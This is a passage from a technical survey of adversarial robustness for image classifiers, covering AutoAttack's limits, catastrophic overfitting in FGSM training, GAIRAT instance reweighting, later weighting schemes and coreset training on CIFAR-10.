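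*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saves compute by leaving out FAB, cutting the steps from 100 to 40 and testing a quarter of the images. It reports accuracies about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench. Such shortcuts do little harm if every model is tested the same way and the differences between models are large. But with 2,500 test images and an accuracy near 50 per cent, each figure has a standard error of one point. Testing two models on the same images reduces the error in their difference, but a half-point lead would still be weak evidence that one is more robust.

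### Where AutoAttack can fail

Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence. Its settings are the same for every model, which makes results comparable but means it sometimes stops too early. Under AutoAttack, the discontinuous defence still classified 18.50 per cent of images correctly. When they ran Square, one of AutoAttack's component attacks, on its own with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, the defence classified only 8.0 per cent of a 500-image sample correctly.

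Classifiers with a random component are harder to evaluate because the label can change from one run to the next on the same image. FAB stops right at the decision boundary, so it often returns a perturbation that works once and then fails. For such models, Croce and Hein left FAB out, averaged 20 gradients for every APGD step, and let Square keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. Applying the standard version to a randomised model may greatly overstate its robustness. Naseer and colleagues showed that adding uniform noise to each input image was enough to make FAB and Square fail on several adversarially trained networks.

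*Phase-shifted Adversarial Training* (2023), which proposes a randomised defence, removed Square from AutoAttack because the defence's randomness can resist it, which the paper considered unfair to defences without randomness. It reported the Square results separately. However, removing an attack can only raise the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, and a figure from three attacks is not comparable with one from four. Averaging over the randomness, as Croce and Hein did, keeps the attack in the test and gives it a chance to work. Where even that is not enough, the tester has to design an adaptive attack for the specific defence.

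## Single-step training and the collapse that multi-step attacks reveal

A network can withstand the attack it was trained on almost perfectly and still have no robustness against a stronger one. The clearest cases come from training with FGSM, where accuracy under PGD can fall from 40 per cent to zero within one epoch while accuracy under FGSM doubles.

### FGSM with a random start

Researchers had long dismissed FGSM training as ineffective, because PGD broke the resulting networks. Wong and colleagues revived it with a small change. They start each perturbation at a random point $\eta$ in the box of allowed perturbations, take one large step from there, and project the result back into the box:

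$$\delta=\Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\eta+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y))\big).$$

They also shortened training with a learning rate that rises and then falls over a few dozen epochs, and with 16-bit arithmetic. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with robust accuracy under PGD-50-10. All five networks used the same speed-ups.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes |
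|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training. This holds when FGSM is compared with the 45.80 per cent robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published, but that figure came from a different architecture and a weaker attack. The PGD-7 network in the table is a fairer comparison, and it is 4.6 percentage points more robust than the best FGSM network. The speed advantage of FGSM also depends on the comparison. With the same acceleration techniques, FGSM reached 45 per cent robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes and PGD-7 in 17.5, so FGSM was 2.8 times as fast. FGSM looks nearly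 800 times as fast when compared with the original PGD code, which took 4,966 minutes.

The robustness was real, at least on the small handwritten-digit networks where an exact search was possible. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, true robust accuracy was 96.8 per cent after FGSM training and 96.7 per cent after PGD training.

### How one step stops working

Two of the FGSM networks in the table have good clean accuracy but no robustness. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked it in a run without a random start. Around epoch 23 of 30, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1 per cent to 0.0, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7. The last figure is about the accuracy such networks reach on clean images, so the FGSM perturbations were barely reducing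 accuracy.

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly if the gradient is the same everywhere in the box. Until the collapse this was nearly true: the average loss under PGD was never more than 5 per cent above the loss under FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how constant the gradient is by its alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ in the box:

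$$\mathbb E\big[\cos\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big].$$

Alignment is 1 when the loss is linear and close to 0 when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. In the collapsing run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

An invented one-pixel example shows how a single step can miss adversarial examples when the loss surface is curved. The example has two classes, a perturbation budget of 8, and a loss of $L(t)=0.4+0.04\,t(7-t)$ when the pixel changes by $t$. With two classes, the network is wrong wherever the loss exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$, so it classifies the clean image correctly with a loss of 0.40. The slope at $t=0$ is positive, so FGSM steps to $t=8$, where the loss is only 0.08 and the network is more confident than it was on the clean image. PGD with steps of 2 moves to $t=2$ and then $t=4$, where the losses are 0.80 and 0.88, and fools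 the network at both points. Training on the FGSM example does nothing to remove this high-loss region between $t=0$ and $t=8$.

Real collapsed networks have adversarial examples in similar places. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD on one, the perturbations lay further inside the box than they do for a network that has not collapsed.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure in a shallow network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small noise, and setting it to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't trace the failure to individual filters in deep networks.

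### What the random start contributes

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM always moves to a corner of the box, so a network might become robust only at the corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD-10 training perturbation into a corner. The network reached 50.64 per cent robust accuracy, against 50.48 for ordinary PGD-10 training, so the random start's benefit didn't come from variety.

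Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. For an image with $d$ pixel values, they prove that the average Euclidean length is at most

$$\sqrt d\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}.$$

With $\varepsilon=8$ and $\alpha=10$, the random start gives a perturbation about $7.1\sqrt d$ long, compared with $8\sqrt d$ for plain FGSM. The loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance, so a single step works better. If the shorter distance is the whole effect, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness should do equally well. It did, reaching 45.35 per cent robust accuracy against 45.60 with the random start, when both runs were stopped before any collapse.

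Shortening the perturbation raises the budget at which training collapses but does not prevent the collapse. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero again at 10/255. The limit also depends on the data. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, random-start training collapsed at 8/255, with 95.38 per cent clean accuracy and 0.00 per cent robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 6/255, plain FGSM kept 20.6 per cent robust accuracy while the random-start version fell to 0.1 per cent, though each result came from a single run.

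### Gradient alignment as a remedy

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds the penalty $\lambda(1 - \text{gradient alignment})$ to the training loss. The next table gives robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. "Free" training, from Shafahi and colleagues, updates the perturbation and the weights from the same backward pass.

| Training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
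|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 45.10 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58 | 28.88 |
| "Free" training | 45.90 | 0.00 |
| PGD-2 | 48.43 | 9.92 |
| PGD-10 | 50.04 | 33.24 |

The 9.92 for PGD-2 has a standard deviation of 14 points because some runs collapsed and others did not. Training with two attack steps therefore does not reliably prevent the collapse, which matters for any efficient method that shortens its training attack.

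GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower. It takes the equivalent of roughly six forward-backward passes per image, compared with three for PGD-2 and eleven for PGD-10. At 8/255, PGD-2 should be faster and slightly more robust, so GradAlign is worth using mainly at larger budgets. Its $\lambda$ also needs tuning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion set it to 0.2 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 2.0 at 16/255, and 2.5 on SVHN at 8/255. *SORA* uses 0.2 for all datasets when comparing against GradAlign, which may put GradAlign at a disadvantage on some of them.

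GradAlign still prevents the collapse under AutoAttack, but its measured robustness is lower. At 8/255, its lead over the random start shrank from 2.5 points to 1.7 (44.54 per cent against 42.80). At 16/255, the GradAlign network's robustness fell from 28.88 per cent to 20.56, a loss of more than a quarter, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion regard this as the usual drop. They give no AutoAttack figure for PGD-10 at 16/255, so the gap between the two methods at that budget remains uncertain.

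They also distinguish the collapse from *robust overfitting*, a slow decline in test robustness late in adversarial training. A network that overfits this way stays robust on its training images, while a collapsed network is robust on neither training nor test images. GradAlign prevented the collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs, but longer training still reduced test robustness slightly.

### Explanations and remedies since 2025

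Recent work disagrees about how separate these two failures are. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that both share a mechanism in which the network loses features common to several classes, gradually in robust overfitting and almost completely in the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training images that later triggers a particular response. On this view, the network overfits to the FGSM perturbation as a trigger, which would explain why accuracy under FGSM rises so sharply.

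*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the collapse. Pan trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM and saved the weights and a running average of recent weights every 100 batches. Within 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44 to 46 per cent throughout.

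Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its level along the whole path, but robust accuracy fell by 69 to 77 per cent of its starting value. Since the loss is nearly flat in this direction, training hardly pushes the weights back. This complements the gradient-alignment explanation, because the loss can be flat there only if the training attack no longer finds the new adversarial examples.

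Weak multi-step attacks can miss the collapse too. Accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255 rose to 86 per cent while accuracy under PGD-10 was collapsing. Three such steps move a pixel by at most 6/255 from its starting value. Wong and colleagues had recommended running PGD-5 on a single training batch as a low-compute check for collapse, but its reliability will depend on the step size. Even 50 steps can overstate robustness. Two networks that collapsed under a more elaborate single-step method scored 25.6 and 24.6 per cent under PGD-50 but only 7.6 and 7.5 per cent under AutoAttack.

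As a remedy, Pan checks accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch and replaces the weights with their running average when accuracy drops more than eight points below its best value. The timing of this reset is critical. In one run, the eight-point threshold led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61 per cent. With a ten-point threshold, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already contaminated, and the same run ended at 7.94 per cent.

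On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. Pan notes that zero collapses in four runs is still compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53 per cent. The resets don't work for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights. They also depend on an alarm that can miss a collapse. In one of the collapsed runs, accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images stayed at 59 per cent to the end.

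How well the fast methods compare with PGD training depends on whether the PGD-trained network uses weight averaging. Pan takes the results for other methods from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which Pan co-wrote and which compares 21 training methods, most of them fast. On CIFAR-10, PGD training scores 44.33 per cent under AutoAttack, compared with 50.45 for Pan's method. With weight averaging, PGD training scores 50.49. This is the fairer comparison because the fast methods in the benchmark also maintain a weight average, and here Pan's method nearly matches PGD training in roughly half the training time. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Pan's method is ahead by 0.25 points. The ranking also depends on the attack. LIET, a fast method from 2025, leads Pan's by 1.3 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 0.5 under AutoAttack.

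### Single-step training on half the data

FGSM reduces the computation each attack needs, and a coreset reduces the number of attacks, so the two can be combined. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022) tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*. They used a stable version of Wong and colleagues' method without the rising and falling learning rate, and trained on either all the data or a coreset of half the data, chosen by one of two gradient-matching rules.

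Training on all the data took 31.1 minutes and gave 47.54 per cent robust accuracy. Training on the two coresets took 16.7 and 16.4 minutes and gave 47.77 and 47.88 per cent. These gains of 0.2 and 0.3 points are too small to count as improvements, because random-start training varied by about 0.6 points between runs in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments. Half the data did preserve the measured robustness, but clean accuracy fell from 86.20 per cent to 82.56 and 82.53.

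None of the three networks appears to have collapsed. Their scores are close to those of healthy single-step networks under PGD. They are far from the scores of a collapsed network, which would be near zero under a strong attack and might be 86 per cent under a weak one. Each network has only one robust accuracy, so we can't tell whether the coreset networks would lose more than the full-data one as the attack gets stronger. The result also doesn't show that the selection rules helped, because no network was trained on a random half of the data.

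Dolatabadi and colleagues also trained networks on coresets with PGD instead of FGSM, then attacked them with PGD-50 at a range of perturbation budgets. These networks behaved more like networks trained with PGD on the full dataset than FGSM-trained networks did. Training on fewer images with a multi-step attack may therefore be safer than training on all of them with a single-step attack if the network must be robust outside its training budget.

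The coreset experiment with FGSM covers only one subset size, so it doesn't show whether a smaller subset would make the collapse happen sooner. At a fixed number of epochs, training on a tenth of the data makes a tenth as many weight updates. The collapses described above came after about 20 epochs on full data, so training on a small subset might finish before reaching that point. But Pan attributes the drift of the weights partly to noise in the gradients, and a small subset gives a noisier estimate of the full gradient, which might make the collapse happen sooner.

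Gradient matching is unlikely to prevent the collapse by itself, because the selection rules compute gradients on examples generated by the training attack. Once FGSM stops finding the worst-case perturbations, even a perfect match would only reproduce the gradient of a training run that is already failing.

Full-data training with a random start collapses on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 10/255, so a subset test is most informative just below that, where full-data training does not collapse. The test would need many runs because collapse is partly random. By the calculation that gives Pan's 53 per cent, it would take 29 runs with no collapses to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the collapse rate is below 10 per cent.

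## Weighting examples: GAIRAT and the attack that rescales logits

PGD with enough steps usually reveals whether a network has collapsed during FGSM training. Weakness is harder to detect in networks trained with GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training). GAIRAT uses a ten-step attack on every training image, and its networks look very robust even under 200-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, however, they are less robust than networks from ordinary full adversarial training.

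GAIRAT doesn't save any computation by itself, but other methods use its central idea, that images near the decision boundary matter most for robustness, to save computation by attacking only those images.

### Counting the steps to the boundary

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, observed that adversarial training requires a lot of network capacity. ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 can fit the clean CIFAR-10 training images entirely, yet after 100 epochs of adversarial training they still made errors on the attacked versions, and the larger network did only a little better. Adversarial training is harder because the network has to correctly classify every perturbed image in a box around each original. Zhang and colleagues argue that if capacity is scarce, training should use it on the images that an attack can easily push across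 the decision boundary.

Ordinary adversarial training does the opposite as it goes on. In one ResNet-18 run, the number of training images that PGD could no longer make the network misclassify jumped when the learning rate dropped at epoch 30 and kept growing afterwards. Most of the training signal then came from images the network already handled well, which Zhang and colleagues blame for robust overfitting. In non-adversarial training, the loss would correct for this, since hard images have larger losses. But adversarial training teaches the network to prevent large losses under attack, so Zhang and colleagues expect the loss to be a poorer guide to which images matter.

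They therefore set the weights explicitly. While PGD builds the training example, a counter $\kappa$ goes up by one before each step if the network still classifies the current image correctly. An image that the network gets wrong from the start usually has $\kappa=0$, and one that flips after three steps has $\kappa=3$. The weight is

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2},$$

where $K$ is the number of attack steps and $\lambda$ shifts the curve. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, give $K=10$ and $\lambda=-1$ as the settings, which produce these weights:

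| $\kappa$ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9997 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.000006 |

GAIRAT then divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. All weights stay at 1 for an initial period (30 epochs in the ResNet-18 experiments), because an untrained network's decision boundary gives little information about which images are easy to attack.

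The curve is very steep. In a batch of 100 images where PGD flips 20 after three steps and never flips the other 80, those 80 together get about 0.003 per cent of the total weight, so the network hardly trains on them. Real training comes close to this. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* that about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2 under GAIRAT. In effect, the method computes attacks on all 50,000 images but learns mostly from a minority of them.

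### The reported robustness

Zhang and colleagues tested a WRN-32-10, a wide and fairly large image classifier, on CIFAR-10. In the table, PGD+ means five random starts of 40 steps each, 200 steps in all. The best checkpoint is the saved network that did best during training, and the last checkpoint is from the final epoch. The figures are percentages, each the median of five runs.

| Training | Checkpoint | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
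|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial training | best | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
| GAIRAT | best | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 |
| Full adversarial training | last | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| GAIRAT | last | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 |

Gaining almost six points under PGD-20 while losing about one point of clean accuracy is a large improvement for this field. The last column shows a small warning sign, because GAIRAT lost more accuracy than the baseline between PGD-20 and PGD+. The drops were 2.2 points for GAIRAT and 0.7 for the baseline at their best checkpoints, and 3.4 and 0.7 at their last. Still, GAIRAT stayed more than four points ahead, and few readers would have doubted it because of these drops.

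GAIRAT's AutoAttack result is good evidence that extra data helps, but almost no evidence that the weights do. In the paper's code repository, Zhang and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 59.64 per cent for a WRN-28-10 trained with GAIRAT's weights and 500,000 extra images. Those images came from earlier work by Carmon and colleagues, whose model scored 59.53 per cent without such weights. The difference is 11 test images in 10,000, and the GAIRAT model faced a slightly smaller attack budget (0.031 instead of 8/255, which is about 0.0314).

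### Multiplying the logits by ten

Hitaj and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, examined the version of GAIRAT trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Their only change to PGD was to multiply all the logits by a positive constant $\alpha$ before computing the cross-entropy. This scaling leaves the network's decisions unchanged. They searched over values of $\alpha$ on three WRN-32-10 networks: one from full adversarial training, one from GAIRAT, and one from friendly adversarial training, which trains on milder adversarial examples.

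On GAIRAT the most damaging value was $\alpha=10$, which lowered accuracy from the reported 53.75 per cent to 43.89 (the abstract gives rounded figures of 55 and 44). Running PGD for 200 steps hardly lowered accuracy. On the other two networks the most damaging value was $\alpha=1$, which is plain PGD, so scaling improves the attack on GAIRAT in particular rather than on networks in general. The 53.75 is practically GAIRAT's PGD-20 figure for the last checkpoint in the table above. Full adversarial training scored 46.73 there, so GAIRAT's lead of seven points would become a deficit of about three.

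Hitaj and colleagues attribute the weakness to GAIRAT biasing the network towards certain images when it rescales their losses. They also point to a loss of gradient flow and to cross-entropy's dependence on the scale of the logits. They are clearly right about the scale. The loss of gradient flow is more puzzling, at least if they mean the rounding to zero that defeats PGD on networks with huge logits. Dividing the logits fixes that problem, but multiplying them by ten makes it worse.

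Rescaling the loss also differs from rescaling the logits. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022), which proposes learned weights, considers an attacker who knows the training weights and finds that treating them as constants doesn't help the attacker, because the same perturbation maximises the loss either way. A positive factor on the loss doesn't change PGD's steps, since PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, but a factor on the logits can change the direction of the attack.

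### Why the scale can matter

Averaging over rival classes is one way this could happen. It is an explanation that Hitaj and colleagues do not give. Xu and colleagues write out the cross-entropy gradient in a form that rearranges to

$$\nabla_xL=\sum_{i\neq y}f_i\,\big(\nabla_xz_i-\nabla_xz_y\big),$$

where $f_i$ is the probability of class $i$. Each bracket is the direction that brings one wrong class closer to the true one. PGD follows the sum of these directions, weighted by probability, and for two rivals $i$ and $j$ the ratio of the weights is $e^{z_i-z_j}$. With scaled logits it is $e^{\alpha(z_i-z_j)}$.

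Suppose the two leading rivals have logits 1.0 and 0.5. The first counts $e^{0.5}\approx1.6$ times as much as the second, rising to $e^{5}\approx148$ times with $\alpha=10$.

Suppose brightening one pixel helps the first rival at a rate of 0.3 and hurts the second at a rate of 0.6. Without scaling, the sum is $1.65\times0.3-0.6\approx-0.1$, so PGD darkens the pixel and moves away from the rival it was most likely to reach. With scaling, the sum is about $+44$, so PGD brightens the pixel. The effect can be stronger with ten classes. If the other eight rivals are at 0.5, the nearest rival gets 17 per cent of the total weight before scaling and 95 per cent after.

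For a large $\alpha$, then, cross-entropy behaves much like the margin loss, which compares the true class only with the highest-scoring wrong class. Measurements by another group, reported in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), agree with this. They attacked the same architecture with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which uses the margin loss. GAIRAT's accuracy was 45.57 per cent under CW, close to the 43.89 per cent under scaled PGD. On the network from full adversarial training, CW was weaker than PGD-100, with accuracy at 53.38 per cent under CW and 49.43 per cent under PGD-100. This fits with $\alpha=1$ being the best choice for that network.

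Averaging misdirects PGD only when the rival classes' logits are close together. Training almost entirely on fragile images might well produce such a network, since spreading probability across classes is an easy way to lower the loss on images it keeps misclassifying. This is a guess, and confirming it would require examining the logits of a GAIRAT network.

The right factor also depends on the network. Xu and colleagues multiplied the logits of a TRADES network by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and saw PGD's success change markedly. A tester has to try several factors or use a loss that scaling doesn't affect, such as AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio.

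### GAIRAT under AutoAttack

Four other groups trained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 without extra data and tested it with AutoAttack, which Hitaj and colleagues did not run. Three are those of Wang, Gao and Fakorede, and the fourth is Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), whose comparison appears in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*. In the table, "Full" stands for full adversarial training.

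| Tested by | Network | PGD steps | Full, PGD | GAIRAT, PGD | Full, AutoAttack | GAIRAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 100 | 48.91 | 54.81 | 44.90 | 33.35 |
| Gao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 20 | 51.16 | 56.29 | 48.57 | 32.57 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 100 | 51.58 | 54.91 | 47.92 | 32.89 |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | 100 | 49.43 | 58.74 | 48.46 | 40.30 |
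| Fakorede and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 100 | 54.45 | 57.09 | 51.90 | 42.29 |
| Yang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 20 | 57.50 | 67.27 | 53.98 | 46.41 |

GAIRAT leads in every row under PGD, by 2.6 to 9.8 points, and trails in every row under AutoAttack, by 7.6 to 16.0 points. The groups' figures differ by several points, but the order under each attack is the same in all of them.

More PGD steps with the same loss would not necessarily have exposed this weakness, and in these tests they didn't. Yang and colleagues also report accuracy under each part of AutoAttack separately. APGD with cross-entropy, which uses the same loss as PGD-20 but more steps and better step sizes, left accuracy at 63.14 per cent, only four points below the PGD-20 figure. APGD with the difference of logits ratio left it at 46.48 per cent, almost exactly the final AutoAttack score. The network's logits had usable gradients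 for finding adversarial examples, but cross-entropy combined them badly.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, would also have revealed the problem, since it left 55.19 per cent accuracy, eight points below cross-entropy APGD. Fakorede and colleagues found the same pattern on their own GAIRAT network, where accuracy was 51.97 per cent under Square and 57.09 under PGD-100. With full adversarial training, Square was much weaker than PGD-100 (60.12 against 54.45). Both groups suspect gradient masking in GAIRAT.

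Zhang and colleagues concede in their conclusion that GAIRAT "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks", citing another paper for this rather than the logit-scaling test. They add that nobody can expect a defence trained against one attack to stop all of them. However, PGD, CW and AutoAttack all search the same box of perturbations, and a perturbation that fools the network does so whichever algorithm finds it. Their argument would be fair if the other attacks used larger budgets or a different norm. Niu, Han and Sugiyama, three of the GAIRAT paper's six authors, also co-wrote the paper by Wang and colleagues, which reports GAIRAT's AutoAttack scores and gives obfuscated gradients as the probable cause of the gap.

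### Why the weights did harm

Fooling PGD explains an inflated score. It doesn't explain why GAIRAT's networks were actually worse than unweighted ones, and the proposed explanations differ.

Wang and colleagues blame the step count, which takes only a few values and depends on the path the attack happens to follow. They show one image that PGD failed to flip in 50 steps, with its loss levelling off after about 14. A version with momentum and a searched step size flipped the same image at about that point. GAIRAT would have treated this image as one of the safest. The step count also doesn't distinguish an image that flips on the tenth and last step from one that never flips. Both get $\kappa=10$ because GAIRAT checks for a flip before each step.

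Gao and colleagues argue that GAIRAT's weighting fails because an image's fragility depends on the attack. The 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD were not the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW, so weights based on PGD neglect images that another attack can flip. If this were the only problem, training GAIRAT with CW should have fixed its accuracy under CW, but accuracy still fell when they tried it. They attribute this to a weight formula that suits only PGD, but it could equally mean that the extreme weights are harmful whichever attack sets them.

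An experiment by Fakorede and colleagues favours the second reading. They dropped the step count and weighted each image's loss by $\alpha e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the network's probability for the true class on the clean image. On a ResNet-18, this raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 51.58 to 54.50 per cent and lowered it under AutoAttack from 47.92 to 45.48 per cent. GAIRAT shows the same pattern more strongly. Since this weight is continuous and involves no attack path, neglecting the easy images seems to be enough to produce the pattern.

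### Later weighting schemes

From 2021 on, several groups designed weights meant to be more robust than GAIRAT's against strong attacks. The table compares each with the unweighted method from the same paper.

| Scheme | Source | Network | Clean, without → with weights | AutoAttack, without → with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-AT | Wang and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | 87.80 → 84.83 | 48.46 → 47.10 |
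| LRAT | Gao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 82.88 → 82.80 | 48.57 → 48.60 |
| VIR-AT | Fakorede and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 86.17 → 87.13 | 51.90 → 51.94 |
| MAIL-TRADES | Wang and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | 86.36 → 84.00 | 53.40 → 53.90 |
| VIR-TRADES | Fakorede and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 85.20 → 84.95 | 53.09 → 54.55 |
| ARoW | Yang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 85.86 → 87.65 | 54.31 → 55.15 |

The first three schemes modify plain adversarial training, and none gains anything under AutoAttack. The other three put weights on the robustness term of TRADES and gain 0.5 to 1.5 points.

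MAIL replaces the step count with a probabilistic margin $m$, the probability of the true class minus the highest other probability, measured on the attacked image. The weight is $1/(1+e^{\gamma(m-\beta)})$, so it falls smoothly as the margin grows. MAIL-AT uses $\gamma=10$ and $\beta=-0.5$, which gives an image with a margin of −0.5 about 11,000 times the weight of one with a margin of +0.5. MAIL-TRADES uses $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=0$, which reduces that ratio to 2.7, and it also keeps the clean loss on every image at full weight. Only MAIL-TRADES kept its robustness gain under AutoAttack, which again suggests that neglecting easy images made the other methods less robust. But the gain was half a point, and clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Raising the trade-off parameter of ordinary TRADES might have had the same effect.

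LRAT, the locally reweighted training of Gao and colleagues, attacks each image with both PGD and CW and weights the two results by how badly they fool the network. Each image has a minimum total weight, so none drops out. The gain was 1.9 points under PGD but 0.03 under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between tests. Gao and colleagues admit that the improvement is minor. Using two attacks per image roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

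VIR multiplies the confidence-based weight above by the KL divergence between the clean and attacked outputs, then adds a constant as a floor. VIR-AT gained 5.4 points over full adversarial training under PGD-100 but only 0.04 under AutoAttack, so evaluating with PGD alone would have greatly overstated the improvement. VIR-TRADES has the biggest gain in the table, but the unequal weights may not explain all of it. Its weights are at least 1.6 and multiply a trade-off parameter of 5, so the robustness term has a strength of at least 8 for every image, compared with 6 in the TRADES baseline. Running TRADES at 8 or above would show how much the unequal weights add.

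ARoW multiplies the TRADES robustness term by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class on the attacked image. It is the only one of the three TRADES variants that improved clean accuracy as well. ARoW also smooths the labels in the clean loss, so its lead over plain TRADES reflects both the weighting and the smoothing.

Newer papers take different approaches. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) sets weights by how much the network relies on an image's background. It reports 54.56 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with per-image weights, 53.73 with per-class weights and 52.99 with fixed weights. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) gives larger perturbation budgets to images that are already robust, instead of changing their weights. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial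 Training* (2023) derives its weights from a worst-case optimisation over images. The 3.5 per cent gain it highlights on CIFAR-10 is against PGD, and GAIRAT also looked good under that kind of attack.

Two recent papers question whether hard images should get extra weight. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) disputes GAIRAT and MAIL's shared premise that networks have not learned such images well enough. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that adding hard examples to adversarial training lowers both clean and robust accuracy on normal examples. The theorem covers only normal test images, so accuracy on hard ones might still rise enough to offset the loss.

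## Training on coresets, and how the comparison with full training can mislead

GAIRAT attacks every training image but learns mostly from a minority of them. A coreset method leaves the other images out, so it doesn't have to attack them. When Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on half of CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 45.07 per cent, compared with 41.39 per cent for the same network trained on the full dataset. With a larger network, full training gave the higher robust accuracy, and with a shorter training schedule the two were about equal. Training length most likely explains these results better than the choice of images does.

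### How the selection works

The selection looks for a weighted subset whose summed gradient is close to that of the whole training set, since training changes the network only through the gradient. In adversarial training, the loss on an image is itself the result of a search,

$$\Phi_i(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i),$$

and changing the weights $\theta$ may change which perturbation is the worst. Danskin's theorem, a standard result about functions defined by a maximum, removes this complication. If a single perturbation $\delta^*$ achieves the maximum, then

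$$\nabla_\theta\Phi_i(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_i+\delta^*,y_i).$$

It is therefore enough to attack the image, hold the perturbation fixed and compute an ordinary gradient.

Suppose a network has one weight, $\theta$, and an attacker can choose between two perturbations, with losses $2\theta$ and $3-\theta$. At $\theta=2$ the losses are 4 and 1, so the maximum loss has slope 2. An attack that found only the weaker perturbation would give a slope of −1, and training would increase $\theta$ when it should decrease it. At $\theta=1$ the two losses are equal and the maximum has a kink, so it has no single gradient there.

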